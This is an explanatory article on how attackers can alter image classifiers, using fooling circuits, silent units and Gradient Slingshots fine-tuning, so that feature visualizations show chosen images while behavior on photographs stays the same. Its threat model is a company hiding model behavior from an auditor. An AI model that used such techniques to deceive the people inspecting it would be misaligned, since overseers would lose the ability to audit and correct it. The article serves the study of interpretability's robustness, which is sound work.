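# Manipulating neural networks so that their feature visualizations mislead

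## What is a feature visualization, and what counts as manipulating one?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that activates one part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers make them to learn what each part of an image classifier responds to. If the image for some part is full of feathers, they infer that the part responds to feathers. Since 2023, several groups have shown that someone who controls the classifier can make this inference unreliable. They modified networks so that the visualizations showed a picture they had chosen, or nearly the same picture for every part, while the networks still labelled ordinary photographs almost as accurately as before.

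An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers, the last of which gives one score per class. Each layer consists of units. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, which slides one small filter across the image to produce a map of activations. The researcher then condenses this map into one number. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), for instance, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues add up the squares of the map's entries.

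A unit can also be a direction in a layer's activations. If $g(x)$ is the list of activations that a layer produces for the image $x$, and $v$ is a fixed vector of the same length, the unit's response is $f(x) = v \cdot g(x)$. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of $v$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers study directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The neuron is in GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

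### Activation maximization

Both common ways of interpreting a unit look for the input to which it responds most strongly:

$$x^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x)$$

Methods differ in the set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidate images. If $\mathcal{X}$ is a dataset, the researcher runs every image through the network and keeps the few with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating images. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible arrangement of pixel values, there are too many to try, so an optimization procedure has to construct the image. Nanfack and colleagues use "feature visualization" for both kinds of image, whereas Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, reserve it for the constructed image and use "activation maximization" as the general term.

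The reason to construct an image is that photographs contain correlations. Dogs often appear with grass and leashes, so dog photographs alone can't show which of these activates a unit. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. They also cautioned that optimization usually produces a single extreme example, which can mislead. One GoogLeNet neuron responded mostly to fur, but its visualization showed what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimized for several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, and the dataset images that activated the neuron included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

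### How the optimization runs

The procedure starts from random noise. A program feeds the noise through the network, measures the unit's activation, and uses backpropagation, the same method used to train networks, to compute how a small change in each pixel would alter that activation. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images; Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) generally ran 512 in *Don't trust your eyes*. When the unit is a class score in the last layer, both groups maximize the raw score rather than the probability derived from it, because an optimizer can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

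Current practice adds two refinements to this loop. Bareeva and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$q^{(i+1)} = q^{(i)} + \epsilon \, \nabla_q f\big(r(\eta(q^{(i)}))\big), \qquad q^{(0)} \sim I$$

Here $q$ is the list of numbers that the program adjusts, $\eta$ converts $q$ into an image, $r$ distorts the image slightly at random, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $I$ is the distribution from which the random start is drawn. If $\eta$ and $r$ leave their inputs unchanged, the rule reduces to plain gradient ascent on pixels. The function $f$ has many local maxima, and gradient ascent tends toward one uphill from its starting point. The final image therefore depends on the start and the route as well as on the unit.

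Plain gradient ascent on pixels raises the activation, but the resulting image looks like noise. Training shapes a unit's responses to photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements. Many of the other arrangements are fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the unit but would not appear in a photograph. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. They attribute part of the effect to the network's architecture. Many layers move their filters by more than one pixel at a time or pool neighbouring values into one. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, it becomes stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, forming a checkerboard that the ascent adds to the image at every step. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

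The function $\eta$ deals with part of the problem. In the usual Fourier parameterization, $q$ holds the strengths of a set of waves whose sum is the image, from broad gradations of brightness down to fine grain. In photographs the broad waves carry far more energy than the fine ones. The parameterization scales the waves to match, so a step of a given size in $q$ changes the broad structure of the image much more than its grain. Olah and colleagues also recombine the colour channels, which correlate in photographs, into new channels that vary independently. Both changes affect which direction is steepest, and so which maximum the ascent is likely to approach, but they don't move the maxima of $f$.

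The distortion $r$ changes the image before each step. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. Optimization then does little to strengthen a pattern that excites the unit only in one exact alignment with the filters, because the next shift breaks the alignment. An eye or a patch of fur can still excite the unit after these changes. Researchers call this technique transformation robustness. It is a form of regularization, the general name for constraints that push the result toward natural-looking images.

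One stronger form of regularization restricts the optimizer to the outputs of a generative model trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look photographic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

### What counts as manipulation

Geirhos and colleagues found that, even with the standard refinements, the images are easy to tell apart from photographs at every stage from noise to finished visualization. The inspector, however, wants to know how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues base their working definition of unreliability on this mismatch: a visualization method is unreliable if someone can change what it shows for a unit while the unit behaves as before on the relevant test data.

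Both halves of the definition are necessary. Setting a network's weights to random values changes its visualizations, but it also wrecks the network's behavior, and a visualization method whose pictures stayed the same would be useless. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes such randomization as a consistency check on explanation methods rather than an attack. Stable accuracy isn't enough to satisfy the second half of the definition, because a classifier can keep its accuracy while individual units exchange roles or take on new ones. The definition also leaves open which images count as "relevant" when comparing behavior.

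In the threat model, an attacker supplies the network and an inspector examines it. Geirhos and colleagues let the attacker change the network in any way, but not the inspector's method, its settings or the random starting point. Their example is a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behavior from a regulator. Nanfack and colleagues describe a model creator who alters the network before the inspector sees it, and assume that the inspector may lack the labelled data that would expose a bias directly. Bareeva and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the distribution $I$ of the random starting point. This is a weak assumption when inspectors use public software with default settings.

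Fixing the visualization method excludes some easier tricks. Earlier work discussed by Nanfack and colleagues showed that whoever runs the optimization can steer the picture by choosing when to stop, but here that person is the inspector, who has no motive to cheat. It is uncertain how often the full scenario would arise. Geirhos and colleagues think it may rarely be plausible and present their attacks mainly as a proof of concept, though they note that other researchers had proposed using feature visualization to audit models.

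### Precursors

The idea of altering a model to change its explanation comes from work on saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which pixels of a given photograph mattered most for the network's answer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the heat maps. Some of the resulting models highlighted the frame of every picture. Others, given an image of an elephant and a fire engine, highlighted the fire engine as the evidence for "elephant". Accuracy fell by about 2% counting only the network's first guess, and by about 1% counting its top five. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the photograph instead of the model. A barely visible perturbation replaced the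 heat map with an arbitrary one while the output stayed almost constant. Also in 2019, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed that training can transform feature visualizations, though they were not studying how to make them mislead. They ran gradient ascent without regularization on ResNet-50 classifiers. With ordinary training, the results mostly looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. With adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to fool it, the same procedure produced recognizable objects, and a given unit yielded the same concept from different starting images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast for a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. Adversarial training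 is not manipulation as defined here, because it also changes the network's behavior, but these results show how much feature visualizations depend on training.

Anders and colleagues explained why a model's explanations can change while its behavior does not. In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants on gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that show the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because "0.4 × income − tax" is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so an explanation based on them makes gender look negligible.

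Images offer the same freedom on a larger scale. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and machine learning researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions. Agreement on the data fixes a classifier's values along this surface but not its slope in directions that lead off it. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target heat map, a second classifier exists that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose gradient map, after rescaling, differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface and $D$ is that of the whole space. The theorem concerns heat maps and does not by itself extend to feature visualization. The freedom is, if anything, greater for feature visualization, because a saliency map depends on gradients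 at or near a real photograph, while an ascent from noise passes through a region where real photographs do not occur.

### Measures

Experiments on these attacks have to measure how much the picture changed and how much the unit's behavior changed. Two metrics can be used to compare pictures. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between two images, or between an image and a description, in the space where the CLIP model places both images and captions. Higher values mean a closer match in content. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is the distance between two images in the internal activations of a neural network, and lower values mean the images look more alike.

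Kendall tau and AUROC are two measures of a unit's behavior. Kendall tau compares how the unit ranks a set of images by activation before and after the attack. A value of 1 means the order is the same, values near 0 mean the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is completely reversed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a given class activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image of another class, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. If the attack changes the order of images within the class, AUROC can stay the same while Kendall tau falls.

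## How can units added to a network make it show any chosen image?

An attacker who can change the network but not the visualization method needs a network that computes one function on photographs and another on the images an optimizer produces along the way. Geirhos and colleagues showed two ways to build one in a 2023 preprint, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Both add new units and leave the original weights unchanged. The first is a fooling circuit, in which a small classifier labels each input as a photograph or a visualization input, and the label determines which of two signals passes through. The second uses silent units, which need no classifier. They output zero until the activation exceeds any level that a photograph produces, and then they dominate the gradient.

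### The fooling circuit

Geirhos and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as their inspiration for the fooling circuit. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. The circuit similarly detects the visualization procedure. It consists of six units, labelled A to F.

| Unit | Output | Role |
|---|---|---|
| F | the original unit's activation | the behavior to keep on photographs |
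| D | any function the attacker likes | the source of the false visualization |
| E | 1 for a natural image, 0 for a visualization input | the classifier |
| B | $\text{ReLU}(D - kE)$ | lets D through when E is 0 |
| C | $\text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$ | lets F through when E is 1 |
| A | $B + C$ | the unit the inspector visualizes |

Here $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. The constant $k$ is larger than any value that D or F reaches, so subtracting it from either signal makes the ReLU output zero.

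Take $k = 1{,}000$ and a photograph, so that $E = 1$. Suppose the original unit responds with $F = 12$ and the attacker's unit with $D = 35$. Then

$$B = \max(0,\; 35 - 1000) = 0, \qquad C = \max(0,\; 12 - 0) = 12, \qquad A = 12.$$

A gives the original unit's answer, and D could have been 5 or 500 without affecting it. This is why the attacker can choose D freely: it has no influence on anything the network does with photographs. Now take an image from the middle of a visualization run, so that $E = 0$, and suppose $D = 90$ and $F = 3$:

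$$B = \max(0,\; 90 - 0) = 90, \qquad C = \max(0,\; 3 - 1000) = 0, \qquad A = 90.$$

The optimizer follows the gradient of A, so this must also come from D. Backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU where the output is positive and blocks it where the output is zero. During visualization, C is zero, and it stays zero if F rises from 3 to 4, because 4 − 1,000 is still negative. No gradient from F reaches the pixels. The gradient from D does reach them through B, so $\nabla A = \nabla D$. Each step therefore changes the image just as it would if the inspector were visualizing D, and the optimizer produces D's visualization.

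This reasoning requires E to be exactly 0 or 1. If E were 0.1 in the visualization example, B would subtract 100 from D and C would subtract 900 from F. Both gates would close, A would output zero, and the optimizer would have no gradient to follow. Rounding the classifier's score to 0 or 1 avoids this. The rounded score is also constant on either side of its threshold, so E adds nothing to the gradient.

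Geirhos and colleagues prove that A equals D when E is 0 and F when E is 1, provided that D and F are never negative and $k$ is at least as large as both. $k$ has to be that large only where it suppresses something, which means at least as large as D on photographs and as F on visualization inputs. The second lemma mistakenly gives C the opposite of E, which would make A zero on every photograph. The equations in the table follow the first lemma, which is correct.

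The second lemma shows that if the natural images and the images an optimizer visits while maximizing D do not overlap, then some neural network equals F on the natural images and D along the optimizer's route, with probability 1 in both cases. The lemma assumes nothing about the optimization algorithm or its random start, so a better search procedure would not by itself defeat the circuit. But it only proves that a suitable E exists, and an attacker still has to train one.

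### Telling photographs from visualization inputs

To train E, Geirhos and colleagues combined the ImageNet training set with snapshots from visualization runs. They ran 35 visualizations for each of the 1,000 class units in the last layer of Inception-V1 and kept 15 images from each run, with more from the early steps, for a total of 525,000 synthetic images. The snapshots matter because the circuit has to route its input correctly from the first step. If E recognized only finished visualizations, the optimizer would start by optimizing F and might then settle on the original unit's picture.

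They kept a tenth of the synthetic images for testing, all from units not used in training. The classifier is small, with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each and a single output. On the test data, it correctly labelled 99.66% of the natural images and 99.31% of the visualization inputs, an overall accuracy of 99.49%.

The high accuracy of such a small network suggests that the two kinds of input differ greatly, and two further tests support this. In one, Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random distortions between steps. The resulting images looked substantially different, yet the classifier detected them just as accurately without retraining. In the other, they used the same classifier on visualizations of a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. Such networks produce more recognizable pictures, which might have been harder to tell from photographs, but the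 classifier still reached 99.19% accuracy.

The attacker can display only pictures that E does not classify as natural, because A switches back to F when E labels an input as natural, and the optimizer can then no longer use D to reach the picture. A painting with the usual distortions of feature visualization would work, since E would not classify it as natural. The circuit would probably be less dependable if an inspector restricted the optimizer to a generative model's outputs, because E might classify those as natural.

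### Swapped visualizations and a painting in Inception-V1

The simplest choice for D is a unit already in the network. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a fooling circuit to the entire last layer of Inception-V1. For every class, F was the class's own unit and D was the unit 100 places away in the list. An inspector who visualized the altered layer would see pictures attached to the wrong classes. Each picture would look ordinary, because it is the faithful visualization of some unit in the original network.

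To show a picture of the attacker's own, D has to be a new unit. Geirhos and colleagues made one with a filter of 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the whole input, and set its weights to the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*, divided by a constant to keep the output from becoming too large. A filter of that size fits in only one position, so it produces a single number:

$$D(x) = w \cdot x + c$$

where $w$ is the painting, $x$ is the input image and $c$ is a constant. Because this function is linear, its gradient is $w$ for every input. Each step of gradient ascent on pixels therefore adds a faint copy of the painting to whatever is already there. If three pixels of the painting have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then ten steps of size 0.05 raise the matching pixels of the image by 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, in the same proportions. The start of the run hardly matters, since no other maximum exists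 on which the ascent could get stuck.

Geirhos and colleagues did the same with Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies. The visualization method recovered all three pictures "to some degree", but its random shifts and rotations distorted them.

A linear response also has a drawback for the attacker, because it keeps rising as the image gains contrast. The ascent therefore continues past a good copy until the pixels reach their limits. The published versions of the three pictures come from runs of 6, 32 and 6 steps, compared with 512 for the unmanipulated visualizations beside them. Geirhos and colleagues chose the shorter runs because the results looked best, and they note that the field has no principled way to decide when to stop. They report that longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. An inspector who ran the usual 512 steps would see a harsher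 *Mona Lisa* than the published one, though it would presumably still be recognizable.

### Why the circuit costs some accuracy

Adding the classifier and the circuit lowered Inception-V1's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 69.146% to 68.744%. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class has one of the five highest scores, fell from 88.858% to 88.330%.

If E never made a mistake and no class score were negative, the circuit would reproduce every score on every photograph, and accuracy would not change. But E sometimes mistakes a photograph for a visualization input. It then sets every gate in the layer the wrong way, and each class receives the score of the class 100 places away. A photograph that the original network labelled correctly now gets the label of an unrelated class, and the right class usually drops out of the top five.

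The sizes of the two drops fit this explanation fairly well. Misrouting a photograph can lower accuracy only if the original network classified it correctly. That network was correct on about 69% of photographs by the top-1 measure and 89% by the top-5 measure. Dividing each drop by the corresponding share gives an estimate of 0.58% to 0.59% of photographs misrouted, or just under 300 of the 50,000 validation images. Misrouting also explains why top-5 accuracy fell further, since the original network had more correct answers by that measure. The estimate is higher than the classifier's 0.34% error rate on natural images in its own test, so misrouting may not account for the whole drop.

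The opposite error, in which E mistakes an image in a visualization run for a photograph, probably does the attacker less harm. The optimizer climbs F for that step and most likely returns to D on the next. Scattered errors would barely affect a run of several hundred steps, but if they clustered in the run for one unit, that unit's true visualization could begin to appear.

### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues designed their other method to show that a network can fool feature visualization without any classifier. It relies on the fact that a search over all possible images usually activates a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. An added unit whose threshold lies between the two levels will therefore stay at zero on photographs and switch on during visualization.

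They tried this on ResNet-50 and replaced the computation in a randomly selected intermediate layer. The layer originally computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(\text{BatchNorm}(\text{Conv}(x, \Theta)))$$

where $x$ is the input from the layer before, $\Theta$ is the set of filters and BatchNorm is a standard rescaling step. The altered layer outputs $\bar{y} = y + \Delta y$, with the added term

$$\Delta y = \text{ReLU}(\text{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b), \qquad \bar{\Theta} = \alpha\,\Theta + \beta\,\Delta\Theta^{\perp}.$$

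The new filter $\bar{\Theta}$ mixes the unit's original filter with a second filter, $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$, in proportions set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The two filters are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of their weights is zero, so moving an input along one filter doesn't change the other's response. The bias $b$ is a large negative constant that keeps the sum below zero on photographs.

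#### A worked example

Let $u$ be the original filter's response and $v$ the orthogonal filter's response. Without the rescaling step, $y = \text{ReLU}(u)$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. Convolution is linear, so the mixed filter's response is $u + 5v$. Suppose no photograph gives $u$ above 10 or $u + 5v$ above 20, and set $b = -20$. Suppose also that the photograph closest to the threshold has $u = 10$ and $v = 2$. The added term is then $\max(0,\; 10 + 10 - 20) = 0$, so the altered unit outputs 10, as the original did.

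A visualization run starts from noise, where $u$ and $v$ are both close to zero. The added term is then far below its threshold, so its ReLU outputs zero and blocks its gradient, and the optimizer follows only the gradient of $u$. For the first part of the run, the optimizer makes the image more like whatever the original unit detects, as it would on the unmodified network. Because the filters are orthogonal, $v$ changes little.

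When $u$ passes 20, which is twice what any photograph achieves, the added term switches on. From there the altered unit's output is

$$\bar{y} = u + (u + 5v - 20) = 2u + 5v - 20.$$

A small increase in $v$ now raises the output 2.5 times as much as an equal increase in $u$, so the direction of steepest ascent is mainly toward what the orthogonal filter detects. If the two filters have weights of equal overall size, $v$ grows 2.5 times as fast as $u$. As $u$ rises from 22 to 42, $v$ rises from 0 to 50. The output is then 314, of which the orthogonal filter contributes 250.

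The example also shows why the added filter has to mix the original part, $\Theta$, with the orthogonal part, $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$. Without the original part, the early climb along $u$ would never bring the added term closer to its threshold, so the term would stay off. Without the orthogonal part, the term would switch on but would push the image further in the direction it was already moving. An ascent that stopped before the threshold would show the original unit.

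#### How large the bias must be

For the added unit to be silent on natural images, $b$ must be at most $-m$, where $m$ is the mixed filter's largest response to any natural image. Geirhos and colleagues give the formula $b = -(\alpha/\beta)\,m$, which satisfies this condition only if $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$. With the numbers above, it would give $b = -4$, and the photograph with $u = 10$ and $v = 2$ would receive an extra 16 from a unit that is supposed to be off. The formula works if $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$ and the orthogonal filter has large weights of its own. In an appendix, they describe the bias only as proportional to the largest natural activation. Since the network's accuracy did not change, the bias in the experiment must have been strong enough, or very nearly so, to silence the unit on natural images.

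#### One picture for 512 units

Geirhos and colleagues built the added filters so that every unit in the layer would produce the first unit's picture. The 512 visualizations were nearly identical, although the units still performed different computations on photographs. The network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change. The fooling circuit lost accuracy whenever its classifier erred, but silent units don't rely on a classifier. As long as a photograph keeps the added term at or below zero, the layer's output stays the same. A new photograph could exceed the largest response recorded so far and activate an added unit, but this did not happen often enough in the validation set to change the accuracy.

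The method also worked in an earlier layer and in more than one layer at once. When Geirhos and colleagues started the runs from a randomly chosen photograph instead of noise, the visualizations of the altered units again came out nearly identical. This happens because the added term is off for a photograph, as it is for noise, and the optimizer still has to pass the threshold to reach a high activation.

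The method needs a gap between natural and visualization activations, and adversarial training narrows it. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found that for some units a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualizations did, so no threshold could separate every photograph from every visualization. They based the bias on the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum, which allowed the most strongly activating photographs to switch on some of the added units. The attack still worked, again producing nearly identical visualizations, but accuracy on natural images fell by 0.14 percentage points, from 63.924% to 63.784%. If the ranges overlapped more, the attacker would have to disrupt the processing of more photographs or leave more units with their original visualizations.

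### What the added units leave unchanged

Both constructions keep a unit's activation value for each photograph the same, except when the circuit misclassifies an image or when one of a few photographs activates a silent unit in a robust network. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly therefore stay the same. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) counts this as a limitation of the attacks, since they change only the synthetic images. In the layer with 512 matching visualizations, the top-activating photographs would still differ from unit to unit.

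Only unit A misleads in the fooling circuit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that D and F each keep their original visualization, so someone who inspected every unit in the altered network, including the new ones, would find F's true visualization, labeled F rather than A. The researchers consider one misleading unit enough of a problem and leave it to future work to build a network in which every unit misleads.

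A network that nobody has tampered with can also contain channels that never activate on photographs. In the 2023 preprint, Geirhos and colleagues ran the whole ImageNet training set through four ordinary classifiers and counted the channels that never activated. They found 8 in ResNet-18, 156 in ResNet-50 and 433 in ResNet-152, which is less than 1% of the channels in each case, and none in Inception-V1. When they visualized some of the silent channels in ResNet-50, the pictures looked no different from those of active channels in the same layer. These channels are unlikely to be wired like those in the attack, but they show that a channel can have a normal-looking visualization even if it plays no part in classifying photographs.

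The wiring is much harder to explain as part of an ordinary network. A standard Inception-V1 has no second classifier attached to its input and no pairs of gates that share a large constant, and its filters do not cover the entire image. A standard ResNet-50 layer has no duplicate set of filters whose output the network adds to that of the first set. Bareeva and colleagues note that such additions give very precise control over the visualization, but that anyone who inspects the architecture can easily detect them.

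## How can fine-tuning alone lead the optimizer to a chosen image?

In Gradient Slingshots, a method developed by Bareeva and colleagues, the attacker trains the finished network a little further, changing its weights but not its layers, filter sizes or connections. Bareeva and colleagues posted the first preprint in January 2024 and presented early versions at workshops of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They published a much revised paper in the main track of the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and the latest revision of the preprint dates from January 2026. The 2024 versions of the method reshape the unit's response in two separate regions, whereas the current one also reshapes it in the space between them.

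### A predictable place to start

Public visualization libraries usually start from random noise with a mean of zero. Bareeva and colleagues drew each entry of the starting list $q$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. In the Fourier parameterization, a list of zeros encodes a uniform grey image, so each run starts from a grey image with a little noise.

A new random seed barely changes where the run begins. If the starting point $q$ has $n$ independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, its distance from the mean is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.28 for a 28 by 28 greyscale image with a standard deviation of 0.01. A ball centred on the mean with a slightly larger radius contains practically every start the inspector could draw.

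Photographs don't look like faint noise on grey, so the attacker can change the unit's response in this ball around the grey start with little effect on how the network handles photographs. The bank in Anders and colleagues' loan example had the same freedom. Unlike the fooling circuit, Gradient Slingshots needs no classifier, because one function can have one shape near the grey start and another near the photographs.

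### A slope that points at the target

Let $f(q)$ stand for the unit's response to the image that $q$ encodes, and let $q^t$ encode the target image. The attacker finds $q^t$ by running the conversion from $q$ to image backwards, so that conversion has to be invertible. At each step, the optimizer uses only the gradient at its current position. The attacker therefore wants a response $\phi$ whose gradient points straight at the target:

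$$\nabla \phi(q) = \gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

The positive constant $\gamma$ sets how steep the slope is. To find $\phi$ itself, one can integrate each coordinate separately. A slope of $\gamma(q^t_j - q_j)$ in coordinate $j$ comes from the function $-\frac{\gamma}{2}(q^t_j - q_j)^2$. Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\phi(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q^t - q \rVert^2$$

This function is shaped like a rounded hill with its summit at the target. The constant $C$ is the height of the summit. It disappears from the gradient, so it doesn't change where the optimizer ends up.

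On the quadratic hill, the slope is proportional to the distance from the target, so the optimizer's steps become shorter as the image approaches it. The ascent settles at the target's own contrast, and a longer run does not oversaturate the picture the way it did with the *Mona Lisa* filter of Geirhos and colleagues. Other hills, such as a cone, also slope toward the target from every side, but a cone is equally steep everywhere, so an optimizer with a fixed step size would keep stepping over the tip.

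### Slingshot zone, landing zone and tunnel

If the unit had this quadratic response everywhere, it would no longer do its original job. Bareeva and colleagues therefore aim for a function that is quadratic only in a chosen region $M$:

$$f^*(q) = \begin{cases} \phi(q) & \text{if } q \text{ is in } M \\ f(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They build $M$ from two balls. The slingshot zone is a ball around the expected start, large enough to contain the likely random starts. The landing zone is a ball around the target, where the slope must fall to zero so that the ascent stops. The tunnel consists of every straight line from a point in the slingshot zone to a point in the landing zone. It includes both balls as its ends, and in the current version $M$ is the whole tunnel.

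In the 2024 versions, $M$ was only the two balls. The formula for the quadratic set $\gamma$ to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the inspector's step size. A single step from the start $q$ then ends at

$$q + \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,(q^t - q) = q^t,$$

so the optimizer jumps to the target at once, like a stone from a slingshot. The jump fails if the inspector's software caps the length of the gradient, a common precaution called gradient clipping. Bareeva and colleagues noted in an early version that a capped jump could fall short and end between the two zones, where their training had not shaped the slope. With the tunnel, the slope also points at the target along the way, so the optimizer can take many small steps.

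A real network can only approximate $f^*$, because $f^*$ generally jumps in value at the edge of the tunnel and these networks compute continuous functions. The network therefore needs a transition between the two shapes. Bareeva and colleagues cite the general result that a sufficiently wide or deep network can approximate such a function, but this does not establish that fine-tuning a particular network will find the right weights.

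Part of the tunnel can also be close to natural images. In the Fourier parameterization, the points between the grey start and the target encode the target at reduced contrast. If the target is a photograph, the far end of the tunnel contains slightly faded copies of it, and the centre of the landing zone is the photograph itself. The attacker can't change the unit's response there without changing its response to the photograph and its near copies.

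### Why the ascent reaches the target

Bareeva and colleagues prove that the ascent converges to $q^t$ if it starts in the slingshot zone, $M$ is the whole tunnel, $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/\gamma$, and nothing distorts the image between steps. The proof needs only the update rule. Inside the tunnel, one step of gradient ascent is

$$q^{(i+1)} = q^{(i)} + \epsilon\gamma\,(q^t - q^{(i)}).$$

Subtracting $q^t$ from both sides gives

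$$q^{(i+1)} - q^t = (1 - \epsilon\gamma)\,(q^{(i)} - q^t).$$

The line from the target to the current point keeps its direction, and its length shrinks by the factor $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. The new point therefore lies on the straight line between the start and the target. That line runs from a point in the slingshot zone to a point in the landing zone, so all of it is in the tunnel, and the same rule applies at the next step. If $d_0$ is the distance at the start, the distance after $i$ steps is

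$$d_i = (1 - \epsilon\gamma)^i\, d_0.$$

Since $\epsilon\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, this approaches zero. The number of steps needed to shrink the distance by a given factor doesn't depend on how many pixels the image has. With $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, 44 steps cut the distance to less than a hundredth of its initial value, whether $q$ has two entries or 150,528.

The lemma applies only to a narrow kind of run. The attacker has to know where runs begin, since a start outside the slingshot zone may lead anywhere. The attacker chooses $\gamma$, but the inspector chooses the step size $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ were between 1 and 2, each step would overshoot the target. The distance would still shrink under the formula, but an overshoot could carry the image past the landing zone and out of the region where the formula holds. Above 2, the distance would grow. The lemma also requires plain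 gradient ascent without regularization, and a unit whose slope in the tunnel exactly matches the one the attacker wants.

Gradient clipping technically violates these assumptions but hardly affects the argument for the tunnel. Clipping shortens a step without changing its direction, so the image stays on the same straight line. Bareeva and colleagues used a cap of 1, so clipping applies only where the distance to the target exceeds $1/\gamma$. The clipped step has length $\epsilon$, which is smaller than $1/\gamma$, so it can't overshoot the target either.

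The lemma does not cover Adam, a popular optimization algorithm, because Adam rescales every coordinate according to the recent size of that coordinate's gradient, which bends the path. It does not cover random distortions either. These are harder still to handle, because the program computes the gradient for a shifted or rotated image that may lie outside the tunnel. Bareeva and colleagues nevertheless found that the attack worked on several larger networks with Adam, clipping and random distortions all in use, although the resulting images resembled the target less closely than in small networks.

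### A two-dimensional example

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network that takes a point in the plane, instead of an image, and classifies it as positive or negative. Positive points lie within a distance of 2 from the origin, and negative points lie in a ring around them, between distances of 4 and 5. The network has five hidden layers of 100 units each and classified every test point correctly. They manipulate the output unit that gives the probability of the positive class.

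They placed the expected start at $(15, -20)$ and the target at $(20, -10)$. Both zones have a radius of 4. The data lie within a distance of 5 from the origin, and no point in the tunnel is closer to the origin than about 18.4, so the manipulated region is far from the data.

The start and the target are $\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2} \approx 11.2$ apart. With the published value of $\gamma = 0.025$, the wanted gradient at the start is $0.025 \times (5, 10) = (0.125, 0.25)$. Suppose the inspector uses a step size of 4, so that $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$. The first step adds $(0.5, 1)$ and leads to $(15.5, -19)$. If the unit had exactly the wanted slope, the run would continue like this:

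| Steps taken | Position | Distance to target | Part of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15.00, −20.00) | 11.18 | slingshot zone |
| 1 | (15.50, −19.00) | 10.06 | slingshot zone |
| 5 | (17.05, −15.90) | 6.60 | between the zones |
| 10 | (18.26, −13.49) | 3.90 | landing zone |
| 20 | (19.39, −11.22) | 1.36 | landing zone |
| 50 | (19.97, −10.05) | 0.06 | landing zone |

The positions after steps 5 to 9 are outside both balls. If the attacker had shaped only the two zones, as in the 2024 versions, the fine-tuning would not have controlled the slope at these positions, and the run could have turned away before it reached the landing zone.

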